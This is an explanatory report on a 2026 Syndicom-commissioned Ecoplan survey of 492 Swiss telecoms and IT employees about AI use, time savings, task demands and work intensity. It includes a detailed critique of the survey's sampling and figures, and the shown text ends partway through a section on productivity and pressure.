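# The 2026 Syndicom study of AI and workload in Swiss telecoms and IT

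## The study, its authors and the Swiss setting

In September 2026 the Swiss trade union Syndicom published a study of how employees in telecommunications, IT and three related industries experience artificial intelligence (AI) at work. In the study, 52% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, and 46% said their work had become more intense. It is unknown how many respondents reported both.

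Syndicom commissioned the study from Ecoplan, a Swiss research and consulting firm. The full German report, *Auswirkungen von künstlicher Intelligenz in den ICT-Branchen aus Sicht der Mitarbeitenden* ("Effects of artificial intelligence in the information and communications technology (ICT) sectors from the employees' point of view"), is dated 26 August 2026. A shorter English text, the *Management Summary*, gives the main results. Most of the evidence comes from an anonymous online survey that 492 people completed in spring 2026. They chose whether to take part, so the percentages describe those 492 people, not the whole workforce.

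### The union and the research firm

Syndicom has around 30,000 members and belongs to the Swiss Trade Union Federation, the country's largest umbrella body for unions. It represents employees and self-employed people from 15 industries, grouped into three sectors: logistics, ICT and media. This mix reflects the merger that created Syndicom, which began work in January 2011. One of the merged unions was comedia, a media union with roots among printers, lithographers, journalists and book-trade staff. The other was GEKO, a communications union. Many GEKO members worked for PTT, the old state post and telephone company, whose successors are Swiss Post and Swisscom. Others worked for firms such as DHL, the telecoms company Sunrise, and Skyguide, which runs Swiss air traffic control.

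The union bargains company by company in ICT. Syndicom's *Industries in the ICT sector*, an older overview, lists agreements with Swisscom and Sunrise in telecommunications, with T-Systems Switzerland and the consultancy Detecon in IT, and with Skyguide for some of its staff. The union seems to have a weaker position in IT than in telecommunications, since it reports only a "social dialogue" with some of the larger IT companies.

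Ecoplan has offices in Bern and Altdorf and works on economic and policy questions. Its project team consisted of Fabienne Liechti, Urezza Caviezel and Mara Häusler. Syndicom's team consisted of Teresa Dos Santos Lima-Matteo, who heads the union's ICT sector, and her deputy, Carol Ghiggi. Three of the union's local sections, ICT Bern, ICT Zurich and the Basel region, helped fund the work. Ecoplan states in the imprint that the report gives the view of its project team, which may differ from the client's.

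Syndicom negotiates over working conditions, so it has an interest in what the study finds, and a line in the imprint does not change that. The text is better evidence of independence, because Ecoplan several times avoids an interpretation that would have suited its client. For instance, when 68% of respondents said that AI made them think more often about their professional future, Ecoplan wrote that worry, interest or a general need for orientation could explain the answer. The union had more influence earlier, when its members commented on drafts of the questionnaire and it sent out the invitations through its own channels.

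### The questions and the industries

Ecoplan organised the study around four guiding questions:

1. Where and how do employees use AI in their daily work?
2. How does AI change their activities and their working day?
3. Which skills and learning opportunities become more important?
4. How can companies and managers shape the change?

Ecoplan chose to study activities, such as developing software or answering customers' enquiries, rather than occupations, because an occupation combines many activities and AI may speed up one without affecting another. The firm does not forecast how many jobs AI will create or remove, since it considers the long-run effects hard to foresee. It also largely left aside how employers use AI to process data about their own staff. The union has demands on this, but the survey offers little evidence for or against them.

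Ecoplan uses "ICT sectors" (*ICT-Branchen*) to mean five industries: telecommunications, IT including Big Tech, contact and call centres, network infrastructure, and air traffic control. The term classifies people by employer, so it includes a payroll clerk at Swisscom but not a programmer at a bank. This matters when comparing the survey with Swiss figures on ICT specialists, which count people by occupation wherever they work.

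Air traffic control fits the list least well. It is probably included because of the union's membership, since GEKO already organised people in that industry. Skyguide told Ecoplan that it does not currently use AI in operations, and Ecoplan points to the special safety requirements there. The few respondents from air traffic control are therefore presumably describing other work, such as administration or technical support, and their answers are not evidence about the use of AI to guide aircraft. Syndicom's web page about the project, *Study*, leaves air traffic control out of its list of industries.

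Companies in these industries both supply AI and use it, which Ecoplan calls a "dual role". About two weeks after the study came out, Sunrise launched an AI assistant for business customers. It developed the assistant with a partner, Phoeniqs, and promised customers higher productivity and data that stay under Swiss control, according to laRegione's *Sunrise lancia una nuova intelligenza artificiale svizzera per le imprese* (2026). Swisscom sells advice on AI, and Netzwoche's *Swisscom verlagert KI-Beratung in Tochtergesellschaft* (2026) reported that in November it was consolidating that business in a subsidiary, Swisscom Digital Technology. Companies in these industries also give their employees in-house assistants, such as SwisscomGPT, myAI and Sunny.

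They are open to change by AI because so much of their work consists of text, program code and data. Researchers use the term "AI exposure" for how far AI could technically support or do an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Ecoplan cites a 2025 study by KOF, the economic research institute at ETH Zurich, which places application programmers, database developers and web developers among the most exposed occupations in Switzerland. Exposure can lead to different outcomes. Avenir Suisse, a think tank Ecoplan also cites, expects AI to complement many managers and highly qualified specialists but sees a more direct risk of replacement in contact-centre and office work. The five industries employ people in both groups.

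The dual role applies more to the companies than to most of the people who work in them, who are mainly users of AI, like office workers in other industries. In the survey, 81% said they actively use AI tools for their work, while only 9% help to provide or run AI systems and 5% develop or train them.

### Time, demands, workload, intensity and hours

Someone who says that AI has made work "lighter" or "heavier" may mean several different things. An invented example separates them.

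A technician at a telecoms company spends four hours of her eight-hour day writing four reports on network faults, each of which takes an hour. Her employer gives her an AI tool that drafts the reports. Each one now takes her 40 minutes, including checking the draft for errors, so four would take two hours and 40 minutes. Her team leader notices the time saved and assigns her six reports instead. These take four hours, so her working day is as long as before.

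| Term | Meaning | What happens to the technician |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | How long one task takes | Falls from 60 to 40 minutes |
| Demands of a task | How difficult or exacting the task is | Could go either way: less writing, more checking |
| Workload | The amount of work she has to do | Rises from four reports to six |
| Work intensity | How much work goes into a given time | Rises by half during the four hours |
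| Hours | How long she works | Stay at eight |

This outcome depended on the team leader's decision, not just on the tool. If the team leader had left the number at four, the technician would have had 80 minutes a day for other things, including working at a slower pace. As Ecoplan writes more generally, "Less time required does not automatically mean the burden is eased."

Work that takes less time can still become more demanding. The technician may finish her report sooner but find it harder to spot one wrong figure in a fluent draft than to write the report herself. She may also find the new way easier. Ecoplan therefore asked whether each activity a respondent had picked now took more, less or about the same time, and separately whether it had become more demanding, less demanding or neither.

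Work intensity appears elsewhere in the questionnaire, in a set of thirteen statements about the working day as a whole. Respondents judged whether their work had become more intense since AI had become more important in it. Ecoplan explained intensity in brackets as a rising pace of work and less time per task. "Less time per task" is ambiguous, because it can mean that an employer allows less time, which is pressure, or that the task needs less time, which is a saving. Most people will have understood it as pressure because it appears next to "rising pace of work", but some may not have, and it is impossible to tell how many from the published figures.

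The survey barely covers workload and hours. Respondents judged whether they could hardly manage their workload without AI, which measures dependence on the tool rather than whether the amount of work has grown. None of the thirteen statements concerns the number of hours worked. The closest ones are about missing time for breaks and a blurring line between work and free time. The 46% figure is therefore about pace, and Ecoplan's questions don't support reading it as "nearly half have more to do" or "nearly half work longer".

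### Social partners and collective agreements

The Swiss call unions and the employers or employers' associations they bargain with "social partners". According to Syndicom's *Collective labor agreements*, the two sides settle the working conditions of a company or an industry largely without the authorities. They write the terms into a collective agreement (*Gesamtarbeitsvertrag*, or GAV), and these terms become part of each covered employee's individual contract. An agreement usually runs for a fixed term, during which both sides must refrain from strikes and lockouts, an obligation called labour peace. Typical clauses cover minimum wages, pay during illness or military service, holidays, working hours and protection against dismissal, according to *The usefulness of collective bargaining agreements* on kmu.admin.ch, the federal government's portal for small and medium-sized businesses.

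A collective agreement signed by an employers' association binds the association's member companies. If the signatory associations request it and certain legal conditions are met, the authorities can extend the agreement to every company in the industry, either in certain cantons or nationwide. kmu.admin.ch's *Federal collective bargaining agreements* gives the scaffolding industry's nationwide extended agreement as its example.

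Syndicom's agreements with Swisscom and Sunrise each cover a single company. The Swisscom agreement is between the company, Syndicom and a second employee organisation, Transfair. Its text, Syndicom's *Collective Employment Agreement* (2024), regulates matters such as probation, standard working hours and timekeeping. The three parties negotiate pay in separate rounds. For 2026 they agreed a rise of 0.9% from April for the roughly 9,500 Swisscom employees under the agreement, with about half set aside for individual raises, according to WageIndicator's *Switzerland* (2026).

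Syndicom published its findings in the last four months of the Swisscom collective labour agreement (CLA) and in the first year of the Sunrise agreement. The Swisscom agreement runs from January 2024 to 31 December 2026, according to Syndicom's *CLA Swisscom*, and the Sunrise agreement runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, according to Syndicom's *CLA Sunrise*.

The Participation Act (*Mitwirkungsgesetz*) sets out the minimum rights of employees and their representatives to receive information and have a say. Where a company has no staff representation, employees hold these rights directly. Ecoplan notes that collective agreements in the ICT sectors specify and extend these rights, and add rights of co-decision, under which an employer cannot settle a matter alone. The social partners decide how far such rights go. This helps explain why a union would pay for a survey of this kind, since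 a collective agreement is an obvious way to secure a stronger say for employees over AI at work, and survey results can support the union's case in negotiations. Syndicom published a list of demands together with the results.

It presented both in Bern on 7 September 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss union analyses AI impact on telecoms staff* reports that representatives of Swisscom, Sunrise and Microsoft attended, and it quotes or paraphrases Carol Ghiggi of Syndicom, Anne-Thérèse Morel of Swisscom and Andreas Gertsch of Sunrise. Ecoplan had already interviewed seven specialists for the study, including one from Swisscom and one from Sunrise, who both spoke from a personnel perspective.

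## How the survey was done and whom it reached

### Preparing the questions

To prepare the questionnaire, Ecoplan read academic and practical publications on AI, the labour market and ICT occupations, and interviewed the seven specialists. Two were from Swisscom and Sunrise, and two were from contact-centre providers. The others were a psychology specialist at the ZHAW university of applied sciences, an economist who studies digitalisation and career choice, and an expert on workplace learning.

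None of the seven spoke for employees. Employees took part through a "sounding board", a group of Syndicom members who helped develop and check the questions. Ecoplan names ten of them, of whom eight work at Swisscom, one at Sunrise and one at Cablex, a network builder in the Swisscom group. All ten are staff representatives or hold union office, and four sit on Syndicom's central committee. None of the ten comes from a contact centre or air traffic control. Ecoplan does not name the members from Google and other Big Tech companies who also took part.

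Ecoplan, the union and these members passed the questionnaire back and forth several times to cover every relevant subject while keeping the questions answerable and the survey reasonably short. For the questions about single activities, Ecoplan listed 23 activities, from software development to purchasing, and let respondents pick up to five.

They also had a stake in the results, and the questions lean towards strain. Of the thirteen statements about the working day as a whole, nine describe a burden, such as time pressure or missed breaks, three describe a benefit, and one, about thinking more often of one's professional future, could be either. This does not prove that the union steered the wording. A study of working conditions has good reason to ask about strain, and another set of questions covered time savings and better quality.

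Respondents could agree or disagree that their work had become more intense. Disagreement could mean either that work had become less intense or that nothing had changed, so there is no figure for falling intensity to compare with the 46% who agreed. The questions about single activities avoid this problem because they offered "more", "less" and "about the same" as answers.

Before the launch, Ecoplan ran a pretest to check whether people understood the questions, whether the answer options fitted, whether the software worked and how long the survey took. It then revised the questionnaire one last time and offered it in German, French, Italian and English. Ecoplan does not report how many people took part in the pretest.

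### Recruitment

The survey was open for 30 days, from 13 April to 12 May 2026. These dates conflict with the published accounts of how the questionnaire was developed. According to Ecoplan's English summary, the questionnaire drew on literature up to July 2026 and on seven interviews held "during the same period". Syndicom's web page likewise describes the questionnaire as based on publications "current as of July 2026", two months after the survey closed.

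The most likely explanation is that Ecoplan kept reading, and perhaps interviewing, after the survey and used the later material only to interpret the answers, which would leave the survey data unaffected. But the order matters for anyone who wants to treat the interviews as separate support for the survey. Some interviewees said that AI can raise the pace of work. If they said this before the survey, the survey tested their expectation, but if they said it afterwards, they may have known the results. Ecoplan gives no dates for the individual interviews.

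Syndicom sent invitations through newsletters, intranet posts, flyers and social media, among other channels. The survey link received 1,167 visits, and 492 people worked through to the last block of questions, which is 42% of the number of visits. This is not a response rate, because one person may have opened the link twice and nobody knows how many employees saw an invitation and ignored it.

Ecoplan analysed only the 492 completed questionnaires, though respondents could leave individual questions blank. It judged the data quality to be high and found no question that respondents systematically skipped. These checks don't cover the people who opened the survey and gave up. Some of them may have been too busy to finish, so the study could underrepresent people with heavy workloads.

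Ecoplan does not report how many respondents belong to the union. Members probably saw the invitations more often than other employees. This matters most for questions about the union's own role, such as whether companies should involve the social partners when they introduce AI. The full German report lists the recruitment channels, but the English summary does not, so someone who reads only the summary will not learn that the client recruited the respondents.

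### Who answered

The typical respondent was an experienced man at a very large company.

| Characteristic | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Industry | Telecoms 50%, IT 28%, contact and call centres 12%, network infrastructure 4%, air traffic control 4%, other 1% |
| Size of company | More than 10,000 staff 60%, 1,000 to 3,999 staff 18%, other sizes the rest |
| Age | 47 on average |
| Gender | Men 75%, women 19%, diverse 1%, no answer 5% |
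| Time with current employer | More than ten years 58%, six to ten years 17%, three to five years 16%, two years or less 10% |
| Education | University or university of applied sciences 42%, doctorate or higher 3%, higher vocational training 24%, vocational training or school-leaving certificate 27%, compulsory schooling 2%, still in apprenticeship 1% |
| Management role | 18% |

Ecoplan does not break the answers down by employer. Swisscom staff are probably the largest group, given the industry, the company sizes and the make-up of the sounding board. However, employees of global technology companies would also fall into the top size band if they counted staff worldwide. Only 14 respondents work in companies with fewer than 50 staff. The survey may therefore describe AI at one big, unionised company better than at the many small IT firms.

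The survey also reached few newcomers. Apprentices made up one per cent of the 492 respondents, or about five people. Ecoplan's conclusions highlight entry-level work because AI can take over the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn. That concern comes from the literature and the interviews. The survey provides almost no evidence on it, since it included so few of the people who would feel the effect first.

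The mix of industries in the sample also affects the overall results. Among IT respondents, 64% said they had become more productive, compared with 48% in telecoms. If the two industries had swapped shares in the sample, the overall figure would have been about 56% instead of 52%.

### Why the percentages cannot be projected

Ecoplan did not weight the answers, because it had no complete data on the employees of the five industries or on the people whom the invitations reached. Weighting can often correct a lopsided sample, but it requires reliable figures on the whole group. For example, if women made up 30% of a workforce but only 20% of the respondents, each woman's answer would count one and a half times, and each man's a little less than once.

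The 492 respondents are a self-selected sample, so their reasons for taking part may be related to their answers. For example, whether employees feel under strain from AI may affect whether they fill in a survey about AI at work. Weighting could have corrected for age, sex or industry, where the true proportions are on record, but not for strain from AI, because there is no record of how many employees feel it.

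For the same reason, it would be misleading to attach a margin of error to the results. For a random sample of 492, the usual 95% margin is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 492) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 percentage points. It would be tempting to conclude that the true share of employees with more intense work lies between about 42% and 50%. But the formula measures only the luck of the draw, on the assumption that chance alone decided who got into the sample. Here people decided for themselves.

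A survey can overstate how many people's work has become more intense if those people are more likely to answer. Suppose the industries employ 10,000 people, and work has become more intense for 3,000 of them, or 30%. Everyone is invited to take part. Of the 3,000, 8% answer because the subject is on their minds, compared with 4% of the other 7,000. That gives 240 answers from the first group and 280 from the second, so 46% of respondents report more intense work. This matches the published result but is 16 points above the true share in this example, far outside the supposed margin of error.

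In general, if *p* is the true share and people in that group are *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else, the survey will show

*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

This expression does not include the number of respondents. With ten times as many, the nominal margin would shrink to 1.4 points, but the survey result would still be 46%.

The bias could equally run the other way, because people with too much to do may be the least likely to spend time on a questionnaire. If employees whose work had become more intense were half as likely to answer as their colleagues, a reported 46% would correspond to a true share of about 63%. Even fairly modest differences in willingness to answer could therefore put the true share anywhere from under a third of employees to nearly two thirds. Nothing in the survey shows which case is closer to the truth.

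AI enthusiasts seem to have taken part in large numbers. In the survey, 77% said they use AI out of personal interest and enjoyment of new technology, and Ecoplan warns that people with a special interest in AI, or with strong good or bad experiences, may be over-represented. Too many enthusiasts in the sample would presumably inflate the productivity figure and could also inflate the intensity figure. Respondents who use AI several times a week or more were more likely than those who use it less than once a week to report higher productivity (58% against 14%) and higher intensity (49% against 26%).

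Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing whom to survey. The Swiss HR-Barometer, a regular survey by the University of Lucerne and the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts, covered 1,597 employees between March and June 2026, almost the same months as the Syndicom study. Netzwoche's *Beschäftigte sorgen sich bei KI eher um den Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) reports that about 30% of them felt that AI and automation eased their work. According to the University of Lucerne's *Data description*, the series uses random samples, and the names for the 2022 and 2024 editions came from a register of the Federal Statistical Office. People could answer online or on paper. The 2026 edition presumably worked similarly.

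Random selection reduces the bias because people are invited whether or not the subject interests them, but it does not remove it, because they can still refuse. The 30% cannot be used to correct Ecoplan's figures, because the HR-Barometer asked a different question of employees in all industries. Probably only a small fraction of its 1,597 people work in telecoms or IT, too few to compare software developers with network technicians. Syndicom's channels reached several hundred people who work in those fields.

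### Comparisons, change and cause

Several hundred respondents from the relevant industries are enough to show that certain experiences exist and are not isolated cases. If some respondents save time on an activity and others lose time on it, both effects are real, whatever their exact proportions in the workforce.

Differences between activities are also more reliable than the totals. If people under strain were over-represented to about the same degree among developers and network technicians, both groups' figures would be too high, but comparing them would still show which group's was higher. That assumption could fail, for instance if developers answered out of enthusiasm and technicians out of annoyance. The groups are also small. Between 24 and 129 people rated how often they use AI for each activity, and even a random sample of 25 people has a margin of error of about 20 points, so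 only large gaps are worth taking seriously. Ecoplan repeatedly flags its small groups and treats their results as hints.

The survey measures change less well, because it took place once and respondents had to compare their present work with their memory of earlier work. The statements about the working day open with the words "Since AI became more important in my working day", so the starting point differs from person to person and may be anywhere from 2023 to the month before the survey. Ecoplan therefore calls the study a snapshot. Repeating it would help only if a similar mix of people answered the second time, because a change in who takes part can look like a change in working life.

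The Syndicom study states that its results "cannot be extrapolated to all employees in the industries examined" and that comparisons within the sample do not establish cause and effect. In one place, however, its wording implies a cause. The questionnaire asked people whether they agreed that they had become more productive *since* AI grew more important, but the report describes this as becoming more productive *through* AI. Many respondents may well have meant the latter, since they were answering a survey about AI. Still, someone's pace of work may have risen since AI arrived for other reasons, such as a reorganisation or a colleague whom nobody replaced.

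The answers of people who never use AI tools illustrate the difficulty. About 26 of them responded to these statements, and 28% of them, or roughly seven people, agreed that their work had become more intense. Since they don't use AI themselves, the cause might be colleagues who now work faster with it, or something unrelated to AI.

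## What employees said about single tasks: use, time and difficulty

### How often people use AI, and for what

Of the 492 respondents, 86% use AI tools at least once a week, including 53% who use them every day. Another 6% never use them. The question covered tools that people use deliberately, such as chatbots, translation tools and coding assistants.

Ecoplan also asked what contact people have with AI in their role, and let them tick several answers. The most common, at 81%, was active use of AI tools. This is lower than the 86% who use such tools every week, presumably because some weekly users ticked only the kind of contact that mattered most to them.

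Another 45% work with software in which AI runs in the background without them directing it, such as automatic meeting minutes, spam filters and systems that sort support tickets. The true share could be higher, because people don't always notice such functions. In contact centres, 58% reported working with such software.

About a third of respondents (32%), and 44% of those in IT, check, correct or assess results that AI produced in whole or in part. Checking affects workload because it uses up some of the time that AI saves.

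Just 31 people said they had no contact with AI at work. About half gave lack of relevance as a reason, and about a third each gave lack of interest, doubts about whether the results are reliable, and concerns about data protection.

How often people use AI depends more on the kind of work they do than on their industry. Of the 25 respondents who mainly work on data and AI, 88% use it daily. Of the 108 in operations, infrastructure, networks and support, 38% use it daily and 21% use it less than once a week or never. Contact centres are the most divided of the three larger industries, with 62% of respondents using AI daily and 10% never using it.

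Most of this use supports work that people still do themselves. In telecoms, 58% ask AI to explain technical questions, 55% have it check their work and 41% develop content with it at least several times a week. Developing content can mean improving a draft or solving a problem step by step with AI. People less often let AI carry out a task largely by itself, such as summarising or translating a text. In telecoms, 31% do this at least several times a week and 42% never do. IT respondents do all four more often, and 43% of them let AI carry out tasks largely by itself at least several times a week.

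Ecoplan did not ask about automating whole work processes, so the survey gives little information about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks while a person supervises them. Someone who supervises agents all day and someone who has a chatbot translate an email every morning would both count as daily users.

Employers provide most of the tools. In the survey, 76% of respondents use an in-house tool, such as SwisscomGPT, and 54% use an external tool that their company provides or licenses. But 25% use free external tools that they chose themselves, and 13% use paid ones they chose. These groups overlap, so the total share using self-chosen tools is below 38%. Self-chosen free tools are more common in telecoms (29%) and IT (25%) than in contact centres (13%). Ecoplan did not ask whether company rules allow self-chosen tools.

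### Use, time and demands by activity

We can learn more about how AI affects work from respondents' answers about specific activities, which they had picked from Ecoplan's list of 23, than from how often they use AI. The categories on the list are broad. "Software and application development", for instance, includes writing code, building features and fixing errors.

A task rating is one person's answer about one activity. The 492 respondents gave 1,684 task ratings of how often they use AI, or about 3.4 each. They chose monitoring and documentation most often, with about a quarter of respondents choosing each.

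The table shows ten of the 23 activities. "Frequent use" means that people always or often use AI for the activity.

| Activity | Frequent use | Less time | More time | More demanding | Less demanding | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development and integration | 87% | 48% | 15% | 39% | 18% | 30 |
| Communication, marketing and content | 73% | 58% | 8% | 23% | 31% | 26 |
| Software and application development | 67% | 49% | 6% | 26% | 20% | 105 |
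| Legal, data protection and compliance | 52% | 40% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 25 |
| Documentation and knowledge management | 40% | 45% | 11% | 14% | 22% | 125 |
| Customer contact and customer service | 39% | 35% | 14% | 17% | 9% | 102 |
| Data analysis, dashboards and reports | 38% | 46% | 6% | 15% | 24% | 73 |
| Technical support and internal service desk | 27% | 23% | 13% | 9% | 20% | 75 |
| Network and telecoms operation | 23% | 17% | 12% | 19% | 5% | 60 |
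| Operation, monitoring and incident management | 17% | 27% | 6% | 17% | 5% | 129 |

Across all 23 activities, Ecoplan reports that the time required was unchanged in 47% of ratings, lower in 36% and higher in 8%. In the remaining 10%, people could not judge. Demands changed less often, and when they did, they usually rose. They stayed about the same in 61% of ratings, rose in 20% and fell in 11%, and people could not judge in 7%.

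Time savings are most common in work with text, code and data. Half of those who rated software development reported needing less time, compared with about one in six for network operation, which includes on-site repairs. The groups are small, but that gap is large enough to take seriously. The 20% who need more time for legal work are probably only four people, so that figure is less reliable.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found a similar ranking when it compared the average time saved on 156 work tasks, each chosen by at least 30 respondents. Coding, data analysis and drafting documents were among the tasks with the largest savings. Ten tasks took longer on average, mainly ones that involved physical coordination or customer complaints. In the Swiss survey, network operation and customer contact also have relatively high shares of people who need more time, although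 more people reported a saving than a loss in both.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* also found that people with less experience saved more time. Those with 20 fewer years of experience saved about two percentage points more. If the same is true in Swiss telecoms and IT, Syndicom's respondents, who are 47 on average, may have reported somewhat smaller savings than a younger group would have.

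### How a task can become faster and harder

Ecoplan asked about time and demands separately, and the answers differed for software development. Of the people who rated this task, 49% said it now took less time, but only 20% said it had become less demanding, and 26% said more demanding.

Among developers, 49% said they saved time and 26% said the work was more demanding, but the share who experienced both could be anywhere from zero to 26%. The two percentages add up to less than 100%, so the groups could consist of entirely different people. It is also possible that everyone who found the work more demanding saved time. Only a cross-tabulation of the answers would show the actual share, and Ecoplan did not publish one.

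The figures do support the weaker conclusion that most of the time savings in this survey did not come with easier work. Even if all of the 20% who found software development less demanding also saved time, 29% saved time without reporting that the work had become easier, which is well over half of the time-savers. For all activities, subtracting 11% from 36% leaves at least 25% of ratings, or roughly two-thirds of those that show a time saving.

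A task can take less time and become more demanding for several reasons. One is that AI takes over the easy parts. Suppose a developer spends ten hours a week on programming, six on routine code and four on difficult problems. If AI cuts the routine part to two hours, she needs only six hours in total, but difficult problems fill two-thirds of that time, up from 40%. She could truthfully answer "less time" and "more demanding", even though the difficult problems are no harder than before.

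The work itself may also change from writing to directing and checking. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 of them completed both questionnaires. Of the participants, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Their effort moved towards telling the AI what to do, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes, which Vella and Blincoe call "supervisory engineering work". The engineers consistently felt more productive, but their experience of the work got worse, especially their concentration and the mental effort required.

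The 82% is much higher than the 49% in the Swiss survey, but the two questions differ. Vella and Blincoe asked about writing code separately from designing, testing, debugging and other tasks, whereas Ecoplan combined writing code and fixing errors into one activity. A developer who writes code faster but spends longer finding its errors could report less time to Vella and Blincoe and no change to Ecoplan. The choice of participants may also explain some of the gap, since Vella and Blincoe recruited largely through professional networks and included only people who already used AI coding assistants.

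Their second questionnaire is more than a year and a half old, and developers have since begun to use agents that do much more by themselves. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Most said that the agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. These developers were also volunteers, so the study is better evidence that some developers experience both effects than of how many do.

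Some demands probably rose for reasons other than supervision. Among people who rated IT security, 32% found it more demanding and 7% less demanding. For data management, the figures were 33% and 7%. These specialists may have to assess AI as well as use it, for instance by judging the risks of their colleagues' chatbots or checking whether an AI product complies with data protection law. This adds work even if AI also helps them write the assessments. Ecoplan asked whether the demands had changed but not why, so the survey cannot separate these explanations.

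More people found communication, documentation, data analysis and technical support less demanding with AI than found them more demanding. Perhaps people can more easily tell whether a result is good enough in these activities, or mistakes are less serious. The survey does not support a general claim that AI makes work harder, because in most ratings the demands stayed about the same.

### The people missing from the percentages

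The time and demand figures appear to leave out everyone who never uses AI for the activity in question. Ecoplan does not mention this, but the percentages in the appendix suggest it.

Human resources work is the clearest case. Twenty-four people rated how often they use AI for it, and 8% of them, or two people, answered "never". For time, the appendix gives 5% more, 55% unchanged and 41% less. With 24 people, 5% is impossible, because one person would be 4% and two would be 8%. With 22 people, everything fits:

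1 / 22 ≈ 5%, 12 / 22 ≈ 55%, 9 / 22 ≈ 41%.

The figures for demands in human resources also fit 22 people. The pattern is the same in finance, where six of the 28 people who rated their use of AI never use it. The percentages for time fit the remaining 22 exactly, but not all 28. In administration and purchasing, they fit 29 people instead of 36, again because seven never use AI. For communication, where nobody answered "never", they fit the full group of 26.

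Two small groups, AI development and legal work, are still one person short after this correction, probably because someone skipped the question about time. The overall pattern most likely arose because the online questionnaire did not ask people who had answered "never" about time and demands. That would have been sensible, since someone who doesn't use AI for a task can hardly say how it has changed the time required. But it would also mean that the percentages for time and demands describe only people who use AI for the task.

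Of the 1,684 ratings, about 340 were "never", which leaves about 1,345. Converting the percentages for each activity back into people and adding them up gives about 475 ratings with a time saving. Therefore

475 / 1,345 ≈ 35%, but 475 / 1,684 ≈ 28%.

The first result is one point below the published 36%. The published total matches a plain average of the 23 activities, in which human resources, with 22 people, counts as much as documentation, with about 111. Adding up the ratings gives more weight to activities with more people. This makes little difference here, lowering the share with higher demands from 20% to 19%.

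Leaving out the "never" answers makes a bigger difference. Out of every 100 activities that respondents rated, the recalculation gives roughly:

| What people reported | Out of 100 rated activities |
|---|---|
| Never use AI for it | 20 |
| Use AI, time unchanged | 38 |
| Use AI, less time | 28 |
| Use AI, more time | 6 |
| Use AI, cannot judge the time | 8 |

Similarly, about 15 in 100 activities became more demanding, rather than 20. These estimates come from rounded percentages and could be off by about a point.

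Both ways of counting are legitimate. The published 36% is how often AI saves time where people use it, while the 28% is the share of all the activities in these people's jobs that have become faster with AI. Neither is a share of working hours. Employees estimated only whether an activity takes less time, so a saving of five minutes a month counts the same as a saving of a day a week.

The correction also changes comparisons between activities, because some have many more non-users than others. Only about a tenth of those who rated software development never use AI for it, compared with more than a third for monitoring. When non-users are included, the share who save time falls from 49% to about 44% in software development, from 27% to about 17% in monitoring, and from 17% to about 12% (seven out of 60 people) in network operation. The benefits of AI are therefore spread even more unevenly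 across activities than the published table suggests.

Another row in the appendix may contain a mistake. For team leadership, the four percentages for time (6%, 59%, 24% and 11%) are identical to the four for demands, so the share who found the task less time-consuming is the same as the share who found it more demanding. This could be a coincidence, but it happens in none of the other 22 rows, and a copying error seems more likely. Ecoplan repeats the 24% for less time in its main text, so the figures for demands are probably the wrong ones, and it would be best not to use them. Without this row, the average share of people reporting higher demands is still 20%.

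### Why 69% of people but only 36% of ratings

Elsewhere in the survey, 69% of respondents agreed that AI lets them complete tasks in considerably less time. This figure is higher than the 36%, even though "considerably" makes the statement stronger, mostly because it is a share of people, while the 36% is a share of activities.

Suppose an employee rates documentation, monitoring and team leadership. She writes documentation much faster with AI, takes as long as before when she uses it for monitoring, and never uses it to lead her team. She would say that AI lets her complete tasks faster, but she would report a time saving for only one of the two activities for which she uses it. If every respondent were like her, 100% of people would report faster work, but only 50% of the ratings in the published table would show less time.

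In the survey, 69% of the 492 respondents is about 339 people. If all of the roughly 475 ratings with a time saving came from them, each person would have reported a saving for about 1.4 activities, out of an average of 3.4 rated. One or two faster activities per person would be enough to produce both results.

The questions also differ in scope. An activity such as customer service contains many tasks, and AI may speed up the written summary of a call without noticeably shortening the whole activity. People may also have been thinking of tasks outside the activities they picked, such as translating an email. For the general statement, people could only rate how far they agreed, while for the activities they could answer "about the same", which people who saw only a small change may have chosen.

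The 36% is therefore not a share of employees, but Swiss IT Magazine's *86 Prozent der ICT-Fachkräfte arbeiten wöchentlich mit KI* (2026) treated it as one when it reported, two days after the study came out, that 37% of respondents said they could save time with AI. The figure is one percentage point too high, but calling it a share of respondents is the larger error, because it makes time savings look about half as common as these employees reported.

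## What employees said about their working day: productivity, pressure and uncertainty

Writing reports faster may make an employee's day better or worse, depending on what fills the rest of it. The table shows how many respondents, in total and in the three largest industries, agreed with Ecoplan's thirteen statements about the working day as a whole.

| Since AI became more important in my working day … | All | Telecoms | IT | Contact centres |
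|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have become more productive | 52% | 48% | 64% | 47% |
| I feel more confident, because AI gives me expert support and is always available | 49% | 47% | 48% | 54% |
| I enjoy my work more | 40% | 40% | 41% | 38% |
| I more often work on several tasks at once | 49% | 45% | 54% | 50% |
| my work has become more intense | 46% | 45% | 51% | 47% |
| I am more often unsure whether my results, or the AI's, contain errors | 44% | 43% | 48% | 44% |
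| I feel pressed to deliver results faster with the help of AI | about 43% | 42% | 44% | 42% |
| I am more often unsure whether I am following all internal rules | about 38% | 37% | 40% | 36% |
| I feel more time pressure | about 37% | 36% | 40% | 36% |
| technological change more often leaves me overwhelmed or stressed | about 33% | 33% | 34% | 31% |
| the line between work and free time blurs more | about 25% | 24% | 26% | 29% |
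| I more often lack time for breaks | about 25% | 22% | 27% | 29% |
| I think more often about my professional future | 68% | 70% | 68% | 64% |

The figures marked "about" are averages across the three industries, weighted by number of respondents (roughly 245, 140 and 60). For the other seven statements, the same calculation comes within about a point of the overall figure Ecoplan reports.

### Productivity, pressure and doubt

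Only 52% of respondents agreed that they had become more productive. In a separate set of questions, 69% agreed that AI lets them complete tasks in considerably less time, and 63% that it improves the quality of their results. At least 17% of respondents therefore reported saving time on some tasks but did not agree that they had become more productive. They may save time on only a small part of their work, or lose it again by checking what the AI produced.

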